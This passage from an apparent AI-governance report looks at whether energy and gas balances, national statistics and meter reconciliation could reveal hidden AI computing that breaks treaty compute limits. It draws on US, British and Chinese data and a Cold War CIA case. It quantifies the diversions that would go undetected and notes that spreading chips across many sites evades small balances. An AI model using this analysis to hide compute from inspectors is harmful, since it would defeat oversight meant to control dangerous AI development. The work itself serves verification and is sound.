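California accounts for three-quarters of the national figure, and without it the remainder is 0.3% of consumption. The state is very unlikely to be losing a seventh of its gas. Differences between companies' accounting systems, which EIA gives as one possible cause, are a better explanation. The zero for the District of Columbia is also odd, because independent measurements almost never balance exactly. Somebody may have recorded the whole gap as a known loss.

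The national figure is erratic too. In EIA's *U.S. Natural Gas Balancing Item* (2026), recorded supply exceeded recorded use by an average of 360 billion cubic feet a year from 2015 to 2024. The gap fell from 528 billion in 2022 to 25 billion in 2023, then rose to 391 billion in 2024. Leaks and theft can't have almost stopped in 2023 and then resumed, so most of this variation must come from the records. EIA's *Natural Gas Monthly* (2026) lists temperature and pressure conversions, billing practices and gaps in survey coverage among the causes.

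The standard deviation over those ten years is about 150 billion cubic feet, or 0.45% of consumption. By the 3.29 rule, a new diversion would have to reach roughly 490 billion cubic feet a year to be detectable, enough to generate 6,800 MW and power more than 5 million H100s. The national gas balance is therefore too noisy to reveal a hidden gas-fired computing site.

### Who pays for the missing gas

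Company balances get more scrutiny because customers usually pay for missing gas. *Lost Gas* (Litvak, 2017) reported that Peoples Natural Gas, a Pennsylvania utility, could not account for 4.4% of its gas in 2015, and that its customers had paid millions of dollars for unaccounted-for gas.

Some states limit these charges. Under the Texas Administrative Code, a distribution company cannot charge customers for lost gas above 5% of its intake, and the limit for a transmission company is 3%. Regulators presume that the whole residual is lost gas unless the company proves otherwise. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Finalizes Rulemaking to Establish a Uniform Definition* (2013) reports that the commission voted for a uniform definition and loss limits that year. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the limit started at 5% and fell by half a percentage point a year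 to 3%. A company above the limit has to overcome a presumption that it cannot recover the cost. The state's *Natural Gas Distribution Company PA PUC Reporting Requirements* (2026) still include a report on unaccounted-for gas. Practice varies elsewhere, and PHMSA found that some state agencies ignore the residual when they set rates.

A cap gives a company a reason to reduce large losses but little reason to investigate losses below it. If a utility that takes in 100 billion cubic feet a year normally has a residual of 1%, another 2% could disappear before the residual reached a 3% cap. That gas could generate 28 MW, enough for about 21,000 H100s.

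### Britain's unidentified gas

Britain calculates its residual every day in each of 13 local zones. Joint Office's *Strand 2 Unidentified Gas Analysis* (2026), from the body that administers the gas industry's rules, gives the formula:

unidentified gas = gas entering the zone − shrinkage − daily-metered use − estimated use by other customers.

Shrinkage is the pipeline companies' estimate of leakage and similar losses. A model estimates the last term, household demand, because most homes have no daily reading in the accounts. When the model underestimates household demand, the difference becomes unidentified gas. Joint Office (2026) found a correlation of −76% between the household model's error and the national residual, which means the error accounts for more than half of the variation in the residual. In individual zones the correlation ranged from −58% to −88%. An inspector who treated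 a high daily figure for unidentified gas as a sign of theft would mostly be investigating errors in the demand model.

Corrections follow as companies read the meters. They can continue for about two years under rules that took effect in April 2026, according to Joint Office's *Allocation of Unidentified Gas Expert (AUGE) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Ofgem, the energy regulator, put the residual for the year to September 2025 at 16,412 gigawatt-hours (GWh), worth £545 million, in its decision *Uniform Network Code (UNC) 0843* (2026). Xoserve (2025), which runs the industry's central data service, puts unidentified gas at about 3% of throughput.

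An appointed expert, currently the firm Engage Consulting, decides how to share this cost among types of customer. The expert estimates how much gas each cause accounts for and which customers contribute to it, then gives each type of customer a weighting factor. For 2024–25, the expert attributed 7,761 GWh to specific causes, including 6,362 GWh (82%) to theft and 997 GWh to the temperature that meters assume (Joint Office, 2024). That total is less than half of the year's 16,412 GWh residual, so theft accounts for only 39% of the residual even if the estimate is right.

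Ofgem's *Energy Price Cap* (2025) reports that the expert had identified 25 causes but quantified only 11. The unexplained share has grown, as the estimates covered 84.1% of the expected residual in the 2022–23 statement but 64.8% in the 2025–26 statement. The expert had already warned that new causes were hard to identify and that finer analysis brought diminishing returns (Joint Office, 2024). Joint Office's *Final Allocation of Unidentified Gas Statement* (2024) describes four possible improvements that the expert examined and rejected for lack of data. The 2025–26 weighting factors will now apply until September 2028.

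Suppliers objected because Ofgem had used the expert's partial estimate to set the allowance for unidentified gas in household energy prices, which left them to pay for the rest. In August 2025 Ofgem switched to a temporary allowance of 3.17%, based on the measured residual. Ofgem hopes to have a permanent method in place by April 2027, according to its *Energy price cap* (2026).

The other dispute concerns shrinkage. One proposal called for an independent expert to estimate it, because the proposer believed that the pipeline companies understated it by 30 to 35%. Ofgem rejected the proposal in April 2026, finding that consumers would pay more in every scenario it modelled. In most of those scenarios, however, adding a gigawatt-hour to shrinkage reduces unidentified gas by less than a gigawatt-hour, which appears to conflict with the formula above, where the two changes are equal. In the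 scenarios where they are equal, the only net cost is setting up and employing the expert, about £2.4 million in the single year Ofgem modelled, of which £2.0 million is the continuing contract. The proposer's correction would have explained only about 4% of the unidentified gas.

### Checking the balance against the air

Sargent, Floerchinger and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of US urban natural gas emissions unaccounted for in inventories*, measured methane in the air from 2012 to 2020 at two sites in Boston and three well outside it to estimate how much natural gas escapes. They used a weather model to trace 500 virtual particles an hour backwards from the city sites, which showed the air's path. They calculated emissions from these paths and the rise in methane as air crossed the region. Landfills and wetlands also give off methane but almost no ethane, which natural gas contains, so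 the researchers used ethane readings to separate the sources.

They found that 2.5% of the region's gas escaped, give or take 0.5 percentage points. McKain and colleagues, using a different weather model, had estimated 2.7% for 2012–13. Harvard's engineering school described that figure as more than twice the official loss rate. Official estimates usually come from inventories, which multiply the number of pipes, meters and other equipment by an assumed leak rate for each. Sargent and colleagues compared such inventories with tower measurements in four cities.

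| City | Loss rate from air measurements | Emissions compared with the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.5% | 3 times |
| Los Angeles | 2.0 to 2.3% | 2 times |
| Washington, DC | 1.1 to 2.1% | 10 times |
| Indianapolis | not given | 6 times |

Mueller, Karion and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Scaling Urban Methane Emissions* that inventories often underestimate urban methane emissions, sometimes by a factor of two or more. The air method is also uncertain. When Sargent and colleagues used carbon dioxide as a reference for one winter, they estimated Boston's loss rate at 1.7%, which is below the range of their main result but still about twice their inventory's 0.8%.

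The companies' balances do not show a steady loss of this size. In three Massachusetts service areas, ICF International found residuals from −0.2% to 2.6%, while its estimates of escaped gas ranged from 0.6% to 1.8%. At least one area was therefore losing gas while its accounts showed a small surplus.

Part of the difference comes from gas that leaks from boilers and cookers. This gas has already passed the customer's meter, so the company counts it as delivered, but it still reaches the air. *Underestimation of Thermogenic Methane Emissions in New York City* assumes that 0.5% of residential gas escapes this way. The true share may be higher, because emissions rise and fall with consumption, whereas the pressure in distribution pipes is fairly constant all year. *Decadal decrease in Los Angeles methane emissions* found a relationship that would imply a loss of 2.8% of residential and commercial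 gas.

Pipes probably contribute as well. Kenion, Davis and Miles (2026), in *Emissions from Gas Distribution and Postmeter Leaks*, compared methane in Baltimore with hourly gas use. Daily emissions followed gas use after a delay, which suggests leaks beyond the meter. But in the city, where the researchers expect old cast-iron pipes, emissions also peaked in late winter, when frozen ground shifts and cracks such pipes. The suburbs, which have newer plastic pipes, showed no such peak.

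However, air measurements would not expose a hidden generator. The generator burns the methane, so the stolen gas reaches the air mostly as carbon dioxide, which mixes with emissions from the city's other engines and boilers.

### How a steady percentage hides a growing leak

Suppose a company takes in 100 units of gas each year. Between the two years in the table, it replaces old customer meters that read 0.5% low with new ones that read 0.5% high.

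| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas received | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Real leak | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gas that reached customers | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Deliveries on the meters | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Unaccounted for | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The leak has tripled but the residual is still 1%, so a manager who expected 1% would see nothing to investigate. This is why PHMSA calls the residual "not a valid proxy" for undiscovered leaks, and why the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected it as a measure of emissions. The accounts would look the same if the gas were diverted to a generator instead of leaking.

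### What carries over to electricity

Reconciliation is routine because of the money at stake. Britain's transmission operator, National Gas, must investigate its unaccounted-for gas and reports on it every six months. GTI Energy's *Unaccounted for Gas (UAF) Estimates in the Distribution System* (2026) examined measurement and accounting as well as leakage, using records from two utilities. An electricity inspectorate could use the same approach to rule out faulty meters and bookkeeping errors before searching buildings.

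Companies and regulators mostly want to know who should pay for the missing gas, which they can decide without finding it. Ofgem judged the independent shrinkage expert by the effect on consumers' bills. An inspectorate might be willing to spend £2.4 million to explain a few percent of a residual. It also could not adopt the gas industry's tolerance, because a residual of 1%, which the industry considers normal, would be 10 MW on a one-gigawatt computing campus, enough for 7,700 H100s.

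Electricity accounts should balance more closely than gas accounts. A megawatt-hour needs no conversion for temperature or pressure, wires store practically no energy, and modern meters can all record over the same interval. The average electricity residual in Texas, 0.22% of load, is about a fifth of the recent American average for gas. Finding 1% missing from a well-metered electrical network would therefore be much better grounds for suspicion than finding the same share missing from a gas network.

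## Discrepancies and revisions in national energy statistics

Gas companies and electricity markets account for one network at a time, while government statisticians account for every fuel a country uses. The statisticians publish their results, so a foreign inspectorate could study them without access to the country's meters. Wasil and colleagues had this kind of analysis in mind when they cited economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use. Large amounts of energy go missing from national statistics, but usually for ordinary reasons.

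### How statisticians compile a national balance

Statisticians get figures for supply from producers and traders, who report how much fuel or electricity they handled, and figures for use from factory surveys, utilities' sales records and estimates for homes. They convert everything into one unit, often the terajoule (TJ), which is 278 MWh, and put it in a table with a column for each fuel and a row for each flow. One row is the statistical difference, which the United Nations defines as total supply minus total use. It is the national counterpart of unaccounted-for energy.

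*What we can learn from an energy balance* (2019), slides from the UN Statistics Division (UNSD), includes a sample balance for an unnamed country. These are its electricity figures, each also converted to average power.

| Electricity | TJ in the year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 12,611 | 400 MW |
| Net imports | 6,318 | 200 MW |
| Energy industry's own use | 140 | 4 MW |
| Losses | 4,734 | 150 MW |
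| Final consumption | 14,026 | 445 MW |
| Statistical difference | 29 | 0.9 MW |

The statistical difference for electricity is only 0.15% of supply, but the balance is probably much less accurate than that. The grid loses a quarter of its electricity, and a 10% error in that figure would be 15 MW, more than sixteen times the statistical difference. For coal, oil and wood the difference is exactly zero, probably because somebody calculated consumption from supply. If so, it would stay at zero whatever people did with the fuel.

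Real differences can be much larger, as with the balancing item in US gas statistics described in the previous section. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compares fuel supply and use for all of China's provinces together. In the table, a negative figure means recorded use exceeded recorded supply. The power is heat from burning the fuel, and a power station would turn roughly 35 to 40% of it into electricity.

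| Balance | Difference | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| US natural gas, 2022 | 1.6% | 18 GW |
| US natural gas, 2023 | 0.1% | 0.9 GW |
| US natural gas, 2024 | 1.2% | 14 GW |
| Chinese provinces, crude oil, 2009 | −2.6% | −13 GW |
| Chinese provinces, natural gas, 2009 | −8% | −9 GW |
| Chinese provinces, raw coal, 2009 | −17% | −350 GW |

Discrepancies in electricity balances should be smaller because utilities meter most of the flows, but even a small percentage of a national grid's output is a lot of power. According to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 5* (2026), the United Kingdom generated 293.6 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 33.5 GW, so each 0.1% is about 34 MW, enough to power about 26,000 H100s.

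Some gaps come only from how statisticians arrange the tables. The UK government's *Improvements to electricity supply and consumption statistics* (2026) explains that one British table grouped consumption differently from another, so readers could not match the two. The tables also had no separate figure for the electricity that power stations used in generating. Subtracting one total from the other could have produced a gap when no energy was missing.

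### China's missing coal

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes a national energy balance and one for each of 30 provinces. The provincial figures should add up to the national total, but Guan and colleagues found that the provinces together reported far more coal than the national balance.

| Year | National figure (million tonnes) | Sum of provinces (million tonnes) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
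| 2007 | 2,588 | 3,209 | 24% |
| 2008 | 2,810 | 3,361 | 20% |
| 2009 | 2,966 | 3,562 | 20% |
| 2010 | 3,163 | 3,910 | 24% |

The 2010 gap of 747 million tonnes was the main reason two estimates of China's carbon dioxide emissions, both calculated from official data, differed by 1.4 billion tonnes, about as much as Japan emits. Across all fuels, the provinces reported 20% more energy than the bureau. The difference is about 600 GW of heat, enough for power stations with 35% efficiency to generate 210 GW of electricity. By comparison, all the world's data centres used about 55 GW in 2025.

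The bureau explained that provinces used different factors to convert fuels into a common unit. Guan and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the physical quantities of raw coal, measured in tonnes, also fail to match. Manufacturing accounts for 37% of the coal gap, coal washing for another 37% and heat supply for 14%. Washing separates coal from rock, and much of what goes in comes out as cleaned coal, so errors in recording it can change the reported tonnage by more than they change the estimate of coal burned.

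Many of the errors began in small firms, which produced 31% of China's coal in 2009 and often had no records and no staff qualified to report energy use. The government had ordered many small mines and washing plants to close, but some reopened or moved, and these had little reason to appear in official surveys. Large companies were easier to count, partly because steel, cement and power production had become concentrated in industrial parks.

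Politics distorted the figures in both directions. Superiors judged local officials by economic growth, so the officials overstated output and often raised reported energy use to match. The provinces' combined economic output exceeded the national figure by 9%. Energy use is a poor check on growth figures if officials adjust one to fit the other, which weakens the method that Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent. The central government had promised to improve energy efficiency by 20% between 2006 and 2010, which encouraged under-reporting of energy use at the national level.

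Guan and colleagues see evidence of distortion in both provincial and national energy statistics. Provincial and national figures for cement, pig iron and steel output differed by only 2 to 3%, which suggests that the provinces were overstating energy use rather than making much more of these products. Satellite data also indicated that the national statistics understated coal use, so the true figure was probably between the provincial and national totals.

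The bureau had revised its national energy figures in 2005 and 2010 without reconciling them with the provincial figures. In 2015 it revised them again, using a 2013 economic census that had reached many small companies missing from its regular surveys. The revision went back to 2000 and raised coal consumption for 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%. This moved the national figure towards the provincial ones, so at least part of the earlier gap was real consumption missing from the national figures.

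This much coal could go unrecorded without anyone concealing a giant project. For example, 60,000 small users burning an average of 10,000 tonnes a year each would account for the whole revision. A coal-fired power station supplying 100,000 H100s would burn about 0.56 million tonnes a year, less than a thousandth of the amount the bureau added. Even an error in a publication can exceed that station's annual consumption. Guan and colleagues give the provinces' coal use in 2009 as 3,562 million tonnes in a chart and 3,512 million in the text, a difference that would supply almost 90 such stations for a year.

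### How much electricity do data centres use?

Statisticians also have trouble measuring the electricity used by computing that isn't hidden. Wang and colleagues report that published estimates of global data centre electricity use in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. That is an average power of 22 to 137 GW, and the difference would be enough to run about 88 million H100s.

A bottom-up estimate starts with the equipment:

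electricity = number of servers × average power per server × hours × PUE.

Suppose an analyst estimates that there are between 30 and 50 million servers, that each draws between 200 and 300 watts, and that cooling and power conversion bring the PUE to between 1.3 and 1.8. None of these ranges is especially wide, but multiplying the lowest values gives 68 TWh a year and multiplying the highest gives 237 TWh, 3.5 times as much. Sales figures help estimate the number of servers, though many of the servers sold are idle or already retired. Laboratory tests measure the power each server draws, but under conditions that differ from those in a working data centre.

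To make a top-down estimate, analysts start with metered electricity and try to separate out the data centres' share. The total is more reliable, but shared meters hide many small data centres, and official statistics often put data centres in a broad commercial category. Definitions also differ. EIA estimates that servers alone used about 7% of the electricity in the US commercial sector in 2025, while the Congressional Research Service puts data centres at 4.4% of all US electricity in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining.

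More recent estimates make the top of the 2020 range implausible. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. If the 2020 figure had been 1,200 TWh, consumption would have fallen by 60% during a construction boom. Bad assumptions or a very broad definition in the highest estimates probably explain the gap, rather than 700 TWh of hidden computing.

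Forecasts of data centre electricity use still disagree. The IEA projected 950 TWh worldwide for 2030 in that analysis and about 1,000 TWh in its November outlook, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project 649 TWh in 2030 for the United States alone, about two-thirds of the IEA's world total. They use planned equipment shipments, models of each device's power use and simulations of cooling systems. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless data centres grow much faster in the United States than elsewhere.

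EIA hopes to replace some of these models with measurements. It planned a second round of its voluntary 2026 pilot surveys, covering at least three more states, and expected to complete it by the end of September. Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November. The national survey that EIA has since proposed would take each respondent about nine hours a year and cost respondents about $1.2 million in total. It would collect data for the previous year, so a new data centre could run for a year or more before it appeared in the statistics, even if its owner answered honestly.

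### EIA's estimates of cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining leaves better public evidence of its power use than most computing. The network automatically adjusts the difficulty of its calculations, so anyone can estimate how many calculations all miners are performing per second. Dividing that by the efficiency of mining machines gives the power they use. Analysts get a lower limit by assuming that everyone uses the most efficient machines available, and an upper limit by assuming that everyone uses the least efficient machines that would still make a profit.

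In early 2024, EIA combined a worldwide estimate of the electricity used by cryptocurrency mining with an estimate of the US share of mining, and concluded that miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, or roughly 3 to 10 GW. Its bottom-up estimate, based on the capacity of the mining sites it could identify, was near the top of that range. That estimate may overstate actual use, because capacity is the most a site can draw and some miners switch off when electricity is expensive.

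Estimates of the power used by cryptocurrency mining in the United States span about 7 GW, enough to run more than 5 million H100s, even though mining is legal there and the total number of calculations is public. AI developers publish no comparable count of their calculations. EIA tried to get better data through an emergency survey of mining companies, but an industry group and a mining company sued, and EIA agreed to drop the survey and destroy the responses.

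### The Urals power grid

CIA analysts once succeeded in measuring a secret programme by its electricity use. *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes how the Soviet Union made material for nuclear weapons in the 1950s in closed cities, built in dense forest and left off maps. One plant, at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which takes an enormous amount of electricity. A plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes, so if the CIA knew the power supply, it could estimate how much enriched uranium the plant produced.

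In *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Lowenhaupt recounts how a colleague, Charles Reeves, did this. Reeves had controlled Boston's power supply from a dispatching office. In 1958 he found a photograph of the equivalent office in Sverdlovsk in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. The photograph showed a large wall diagram of power stations, substations and transmission lines. Censors had covered the names and the meters.

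Reeves recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm because he had seen its line connections in a Soviet trade journal. From there he followed the lines to other stations. A British delegation had visited two of them in 1957 and counted five and eight generators, and the symbols on the wall matched these counts. Reeves also used more than 100 Soviet newspaper and journal references, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs from reconnaissance balloons.

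Some of the best clues were harmless by themselves. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured that distance along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of the city. The diagram also showed large substations that no city needed. In April 1959 he gave the following estimates.

| Site | Estimated power | Later check by U-2 spy plane |
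|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plant, Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15% | estimate about 10% too high |
| Plutonium reactor site, Kyshtym | 150 MW, plus or minus 30% | none, because of cloud |
| Unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura | up to 100 MW | substation layout correct |

Photographs from the U-2 overflight in July 1959 supported Reeves's method and showed that the unidentified complex assembled and stored nuclear weapons. Analysts had to estimate the power from these photographs too, rather than read it from a meter, and Lowenhaupt was describing a success in which he had taken part. Still, the photographs were evidence that Reeves had not used, and the largest estimate was within its stated error.

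Reeves got these figures by tracing the lines that supplied particular sites, which avoided subtracting one large uncertain number from another. Economists at the CIA were separately trying an energy balance, estimating the region's generation and subtracting ordinary consumption. Suppose they had estimated generation at 5,000 MW and ordinary consumption at 3,750 MW, each with a standard error of 10%. The remainder would be 1,250 MW, the same as the total for Reeves's three sites, but its standard error would be √(500² + 375²) = 625 MW. The 95% confidence interval for the secret programme's use would then run from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

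The conditions also favoured him. The CIA already knew or suspected where the sites were, so he had to find only their size. The programme also used a large part of the region's power. Its 1,250 MW was 19% of the generating capacity in the Urals area, which the CIA put at about 6,500 MW in 1961. An error of 15% at Verkh Neyvinsk was acceptable for estimating uranium production, but it amounts to 150 MW, enough to run about 115,000 H100s today.

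### From a discrepancy to a hidden data centre

An inspector who wants to treat a gap in national statistics as evidence of hidden computing has to establish five things:

1. The figures cover the same users and the same period. Otherwise the gap may come from a definition, as it can in the British tables, or from timing. If one agency reports calendar years and another reports years ending in March, consumption that grows by 8% a year produces a gap of about 2%.
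2. The gap is too large for ordinary error. This requires a record of past gaps, and a change of several gigawatts would not be unusual in the US gas balance.
3. Nobody had another reason to misreport. Chinese officials wanted to meet growth targets. A mine may understate its output to pay less tax, and a factory may understate its fuel use to stay within a pollution limit.
4. Somebody really used the energy. Part of the coal in China's provincial accounts probably existed only on paper.
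5. The energy went to computers. Unregistered factories and ordinary theft also use energy that statisticians miss, and a gap in coal or gas may have nothing to do with electricity.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If the inspector were 80% sure of each, given that the ones before it were true, the conclusion would have a probability of only about one in three.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a country has added a hidden load of 200 MW, and its electricity residual normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 300 MW. A 300 MW rise in the residual is then 1.6 times as likely with the hidden load as without it, so they should raise their estimate only to about 8%.

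If the standard deviation were 50 MW, a rise of 200 MW would almost rule out ordinary variation, but a change in definitions could still explain it. If such a change had a prior probability of 10% and would have caused a rise of the same size, it would be twice as likely as the hidden load. Inspectors could often settle the question at no cost by reading the statisticians' notes on methods.

### When a revision is evidence

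A revision deserves attention if it adds electricity use in one place from a particular date and no declared business there explains the increase. It deserves more if independent evidence, such as new transmission lines, points to the same place. If officials have a reason to report low consumption and still revise it upwards, the added energy is more likely to be real, although the revision does not show who used it.

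China's 2015 revision had almost none of the features that would suggest a hidden project. It followed a census, changed more than a decade of figures and added energy across many small users. The revision was important evidence about emissions, but it does not help an inspector looking for a data centre. It does not rule out a hidden project either, because a few hundred megawatts would have been too small to notice among the corrections.

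Revisions can also remove evidence of diverted power. If statisticians close a gap by adding an allowance for small businesses, the allowance also covers any hidden load that contributed to the gap, and later balances look normal. Inspectors should therefore keep the figures as first published and compare them with each revision, sector by sector.

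## Why the undetectable amount grows with total energy use

A hidden load of a few hundred megawatts would dominate one district's energy accounts, but it would be hard to distinguish from the corrections to a country's accounts. Even if the percentage error is the same in both, the country's error is larger in megawatts because its total is much larger. If energy use keeps growing and accounting does not improve, the amount of power that can be diverted unnoticed will grow too.

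### The argument in four premises

1. The relative error of an energy balance has a floor. Beyond some size, a larger system does not have a smaller percentage error.
2. The detectable diversion is about 3.3 times that relative error times the throughput, which is the power flowing through the balance area.
3. Throughput grows.
4. The power needed for a dangerous computation does not grow with it.

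If r is the relative standard error and P the throughput, then

detectable diversion = 3.29 × r × P.

Let W be the power that the dangerous computation needs. The detectable diversion grows with P and reaches W when P = W/(3.29 × r). In any larger system, someone could run the computation with less than a 95% chance of detection. In a system ten times that size, the detectable diversion would be 10W, enough power for ten such computations.

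The size at which this happens depends on what an agreement forbids. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table assumes that an evader spreads the run evenly over a year on H100s at their full rated speed, and that the balance has a sigma of 0.1%.

| Limit on a training run | Steady power for a year | Largest system in which the balance would reveal it |
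|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 42 kW | 13 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 420 kW | 130 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | 42 MW | 13 GW |

On a one-gigawatt campus, such a balance would enforce the loosest of these limits and neither of the others.

### From one data centre to the whole world

If the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024 was 1.5% of the world's electricity, the world used about 27,700 TWh that year. That is an average of 3.2 terawatts (TW), or 3.2 million megawatts. The table gives the detectable diversion for systems up to that size and for one about 300 times larger, along with the number of H100-equivalents the diverted power could run at 1.3 kW each.

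| Throughput | Sigma of 1% | Sigma of 0.1% | Sigma of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 3.3 MW (2,500) | 330 kW (250) | 33 kW (25) |
| 1 GW | 33 MW (25,000) | 3.3 MW (2,500) | 330 kW (250) |
| 100 GW | 3.3 GW (2.5 million) | 330 MW (250,000) | 33 MW (25,000) |
| 3.2 TW (world electricity today) | 105 GW (81 million) | 10.5 GW (8.1 million) | 1.1 GW (810,000) |
| 1,000 TW (extrapolation) | 33 TW (25 billion) | 3.3 TW (2.5 billion) | 330 GW (250 million) |

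The 100 GW row is close to what forecasters expect all the world's data centres to draw in 2030. For a well-run grid, the first two columns are the realistic ones, since the yearly residual in Texas varied by 0.13 to 0.23% of load. A sigma of 0.01% would be less than a twentieth of the metering error on a well-equipped 200 MW connection. For the world, even a sigma of 1% may be optimistic, because national statistics contain larger gaps. At 1%, the undetectable amount is about twice the power that all data centres used in 2025.

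### Sixteen H100s in one gigawatt

Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters, draw about 21 kW, so finding them within a flow of 1 GW would require

r = 21 kW/(3.29 × 1 GW) = 6 parts per million.

The required sigma depends slightly on the power per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW, which gives 5 parts per million. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and its network, then by 1.14 for cooling and power conversion at a specialized AI data centre. This gives 1.45 kW for a 700-watt H100 and a required sigma of 7 parts per million.

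Six parts per million of a gigawatt is 6 kW. If the campus loses 20 MW in its cables and transformers, engineers would have to know that loss to within 0.03%. Cables a tenth of a degree warmer than the engineers assumed would cause an error that large, so better meters alone would not be enough.

### How much of the error is shared

The claim that relative error has a floor fails if every meter errs independently. Suppose a growing system adds more meters of the same size, each carrying a flow f with a random error e. The undetectable amount then grows only with the square root of throughput. With a shared error b as well,

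detectable diversion = 3.29 × √(e² × f × P + b² × P²).

The table uses meters that carry 1 MW each, with a random error of 0.5%, and ignores losses.

| Throughput | Independent errors only | With a shared error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 165 kW (130 H100s) | 370 kW (280 H100s) |
| 1 GW | 520 kW (400 H100s) | 3.3 MW (2,600 H100s) |
| 100 GW | 5.2 MW (4,000 H100s) | 330 MW (250,000 H100s) |
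| 3.2 TW | 29 MW (23,000 H100s) | 10.5 GW (8.1 million H100s) |
| 1,000 TW | 520 MW (400,000 H100s) | 3.3 TW (2.5 billion H100s) |

If errors are independent, the undetectable amount grows only tenfold when the system grows a hundredfold. This is slow enough that a balance of the world's electricity could in principle reveal a cluster of 23,000 H100s.

With a smaller shared error, the undetectable amount still becomes proportional to throughput, but only in a larger system. At 10 parts per million, the shared error exceeds the random error once the system has 250,000 of these meters, or 250 GW.

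It is less clear how widely errors are shared. If all the meters within each of 100 equally sized countries shared an error of 0.1%, and each country's error were independent of the others, the error of the world total would be 0.01%. But manufacturers sell the same meters in many countries, so the errors would not be fully independent. Growth within those countries would not reduce the 0.01%, because new meters would have the same calibration and designs.

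### Whether better meters can keep up

To keep the smallest detectable diversion constant, accountants would have to halve their relative error each time total energy use doubled. Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, and at that rate it doubles every four and a half years.

Meter standards have improved much more slowly. The best accuracy class in the American standards halved from 0.2 to 0.1 between 1997 and 2022. This improvement applies only to the meter, not to the transformers or the loss estimate.

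Meters may have improved slowly because of weak demand more than physical limits. A billing error of 0.1% rarely justifies a more expensive meter, but an inspectorate might pay for one. The best national laboratories can measure electrical power to roughly ten parts per million under controlled conditions, so meters could improve by a factor of ten or more. Achieving that accuracy across a public grid, where losses are estimated, would be much harder. Better instruments could delay the problem by some decades but would probably not remove it.

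### Many small balances

An inspector can use a separate balance for each campus instead of one for the whole system. If total energy use grows through the addition of 1 GW campuses, the smallest detectable diversion at each campus stays about the same.

The amount that can go undetected at any one campus rises a little as campuses are added, because more tests mean more false alarms. Suppose each campus has a sigma of 1 MW and the inspector wants a false-alarm rate of 5% for all the campuses together. The detectable diversion at any one campus is then 3.3 MW with one campus, 4.9 MW with a hundred and 7 MW with a million. A million campuses would use 1,000 TW, a million times as much as one campus, but the largest cluster that could go undetected at one site would only double, to about 5,400 H100s.

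The conclusion largely fails against a diverter who needs all the chips in one place, but it holds against one who can spread them out, because no division of the balance guarantees better detection than the total. Sixteen H100s at each of the million campuses would make 16 million H100s drawing 21 GW, yet each campus's share would be only 0.02 sigma. If the campuses' errors were independent, the total would have a sigma of 1 GW and the diversion would be obvious. If they shared an error of 0.1%, the total would have a sigma of 1 TW and the diversion would be too small to detect.

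Small balances also cost more as the system grows. Someone has to install, seal and audit independent meters at every boundary, and a government could refuse access to some of them.

### More computation per joule

The power needed for a given computation is falling, which strengthens the argument, although the argument doesn't depend on it. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, a factor of 1.6 a year, that power halves about every 18 months.

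Efficiency seems to have improved more slowly in recent chips. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that one Nvidia B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, measured by operations in an 8-bit number format. At 2 kW per chip, the upper figure that Teague and colleagues use, a B200 needs 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 1.6 over a generation of about two years, or 1.27 a year. Because 2 kW is a high estimate, the true gain was probably somewhat larger.

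| Cluster | Today | In 10 years, at 1.27 a year | In 10 years, at 1.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 130 MW | 12 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 21 kW | 1.9 kW | 190 W |

At the faster rate, 16 H100-equivalents would eventually draw about as much power as a desktop computer. If throughput also grew by 17% a year and sigma stayed the same, the computing capacity that the undetectable amount could power would nearly double every year.

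Koopmanschap and Barten name two more trends with the same effect. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a dangerous capability, so the limit would have to fall over time. Training methods that need less bandwidth between chips make it easier to spread a run over several sites, and small balances fail to detect a diverter who can spread out. An agreement could slow some of this by restricting research or the production of new chips, but chips people already own would not become less efficient.

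### Whether the danger depends on an amount or a share

The premise about dangerous computations is easiest to defend when the danger does not depend on how much computing others do. For example, a training run that produces a model that can help someone build a biological weapon needs the same amount of computation however much the rest of the world uses.

In a race, a hidden project's share of the world's computing capacity may be what matters. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, relies on this idea. It presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence. Openly declared data centres keep growing while governments hold back improvements in algorithms. The world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and in one branch of the story a covert project has about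 500,000, or 0.25% of that total. Because computing capacity is a main driver of progress, AI Futures Project expects the covert project to fall behind.

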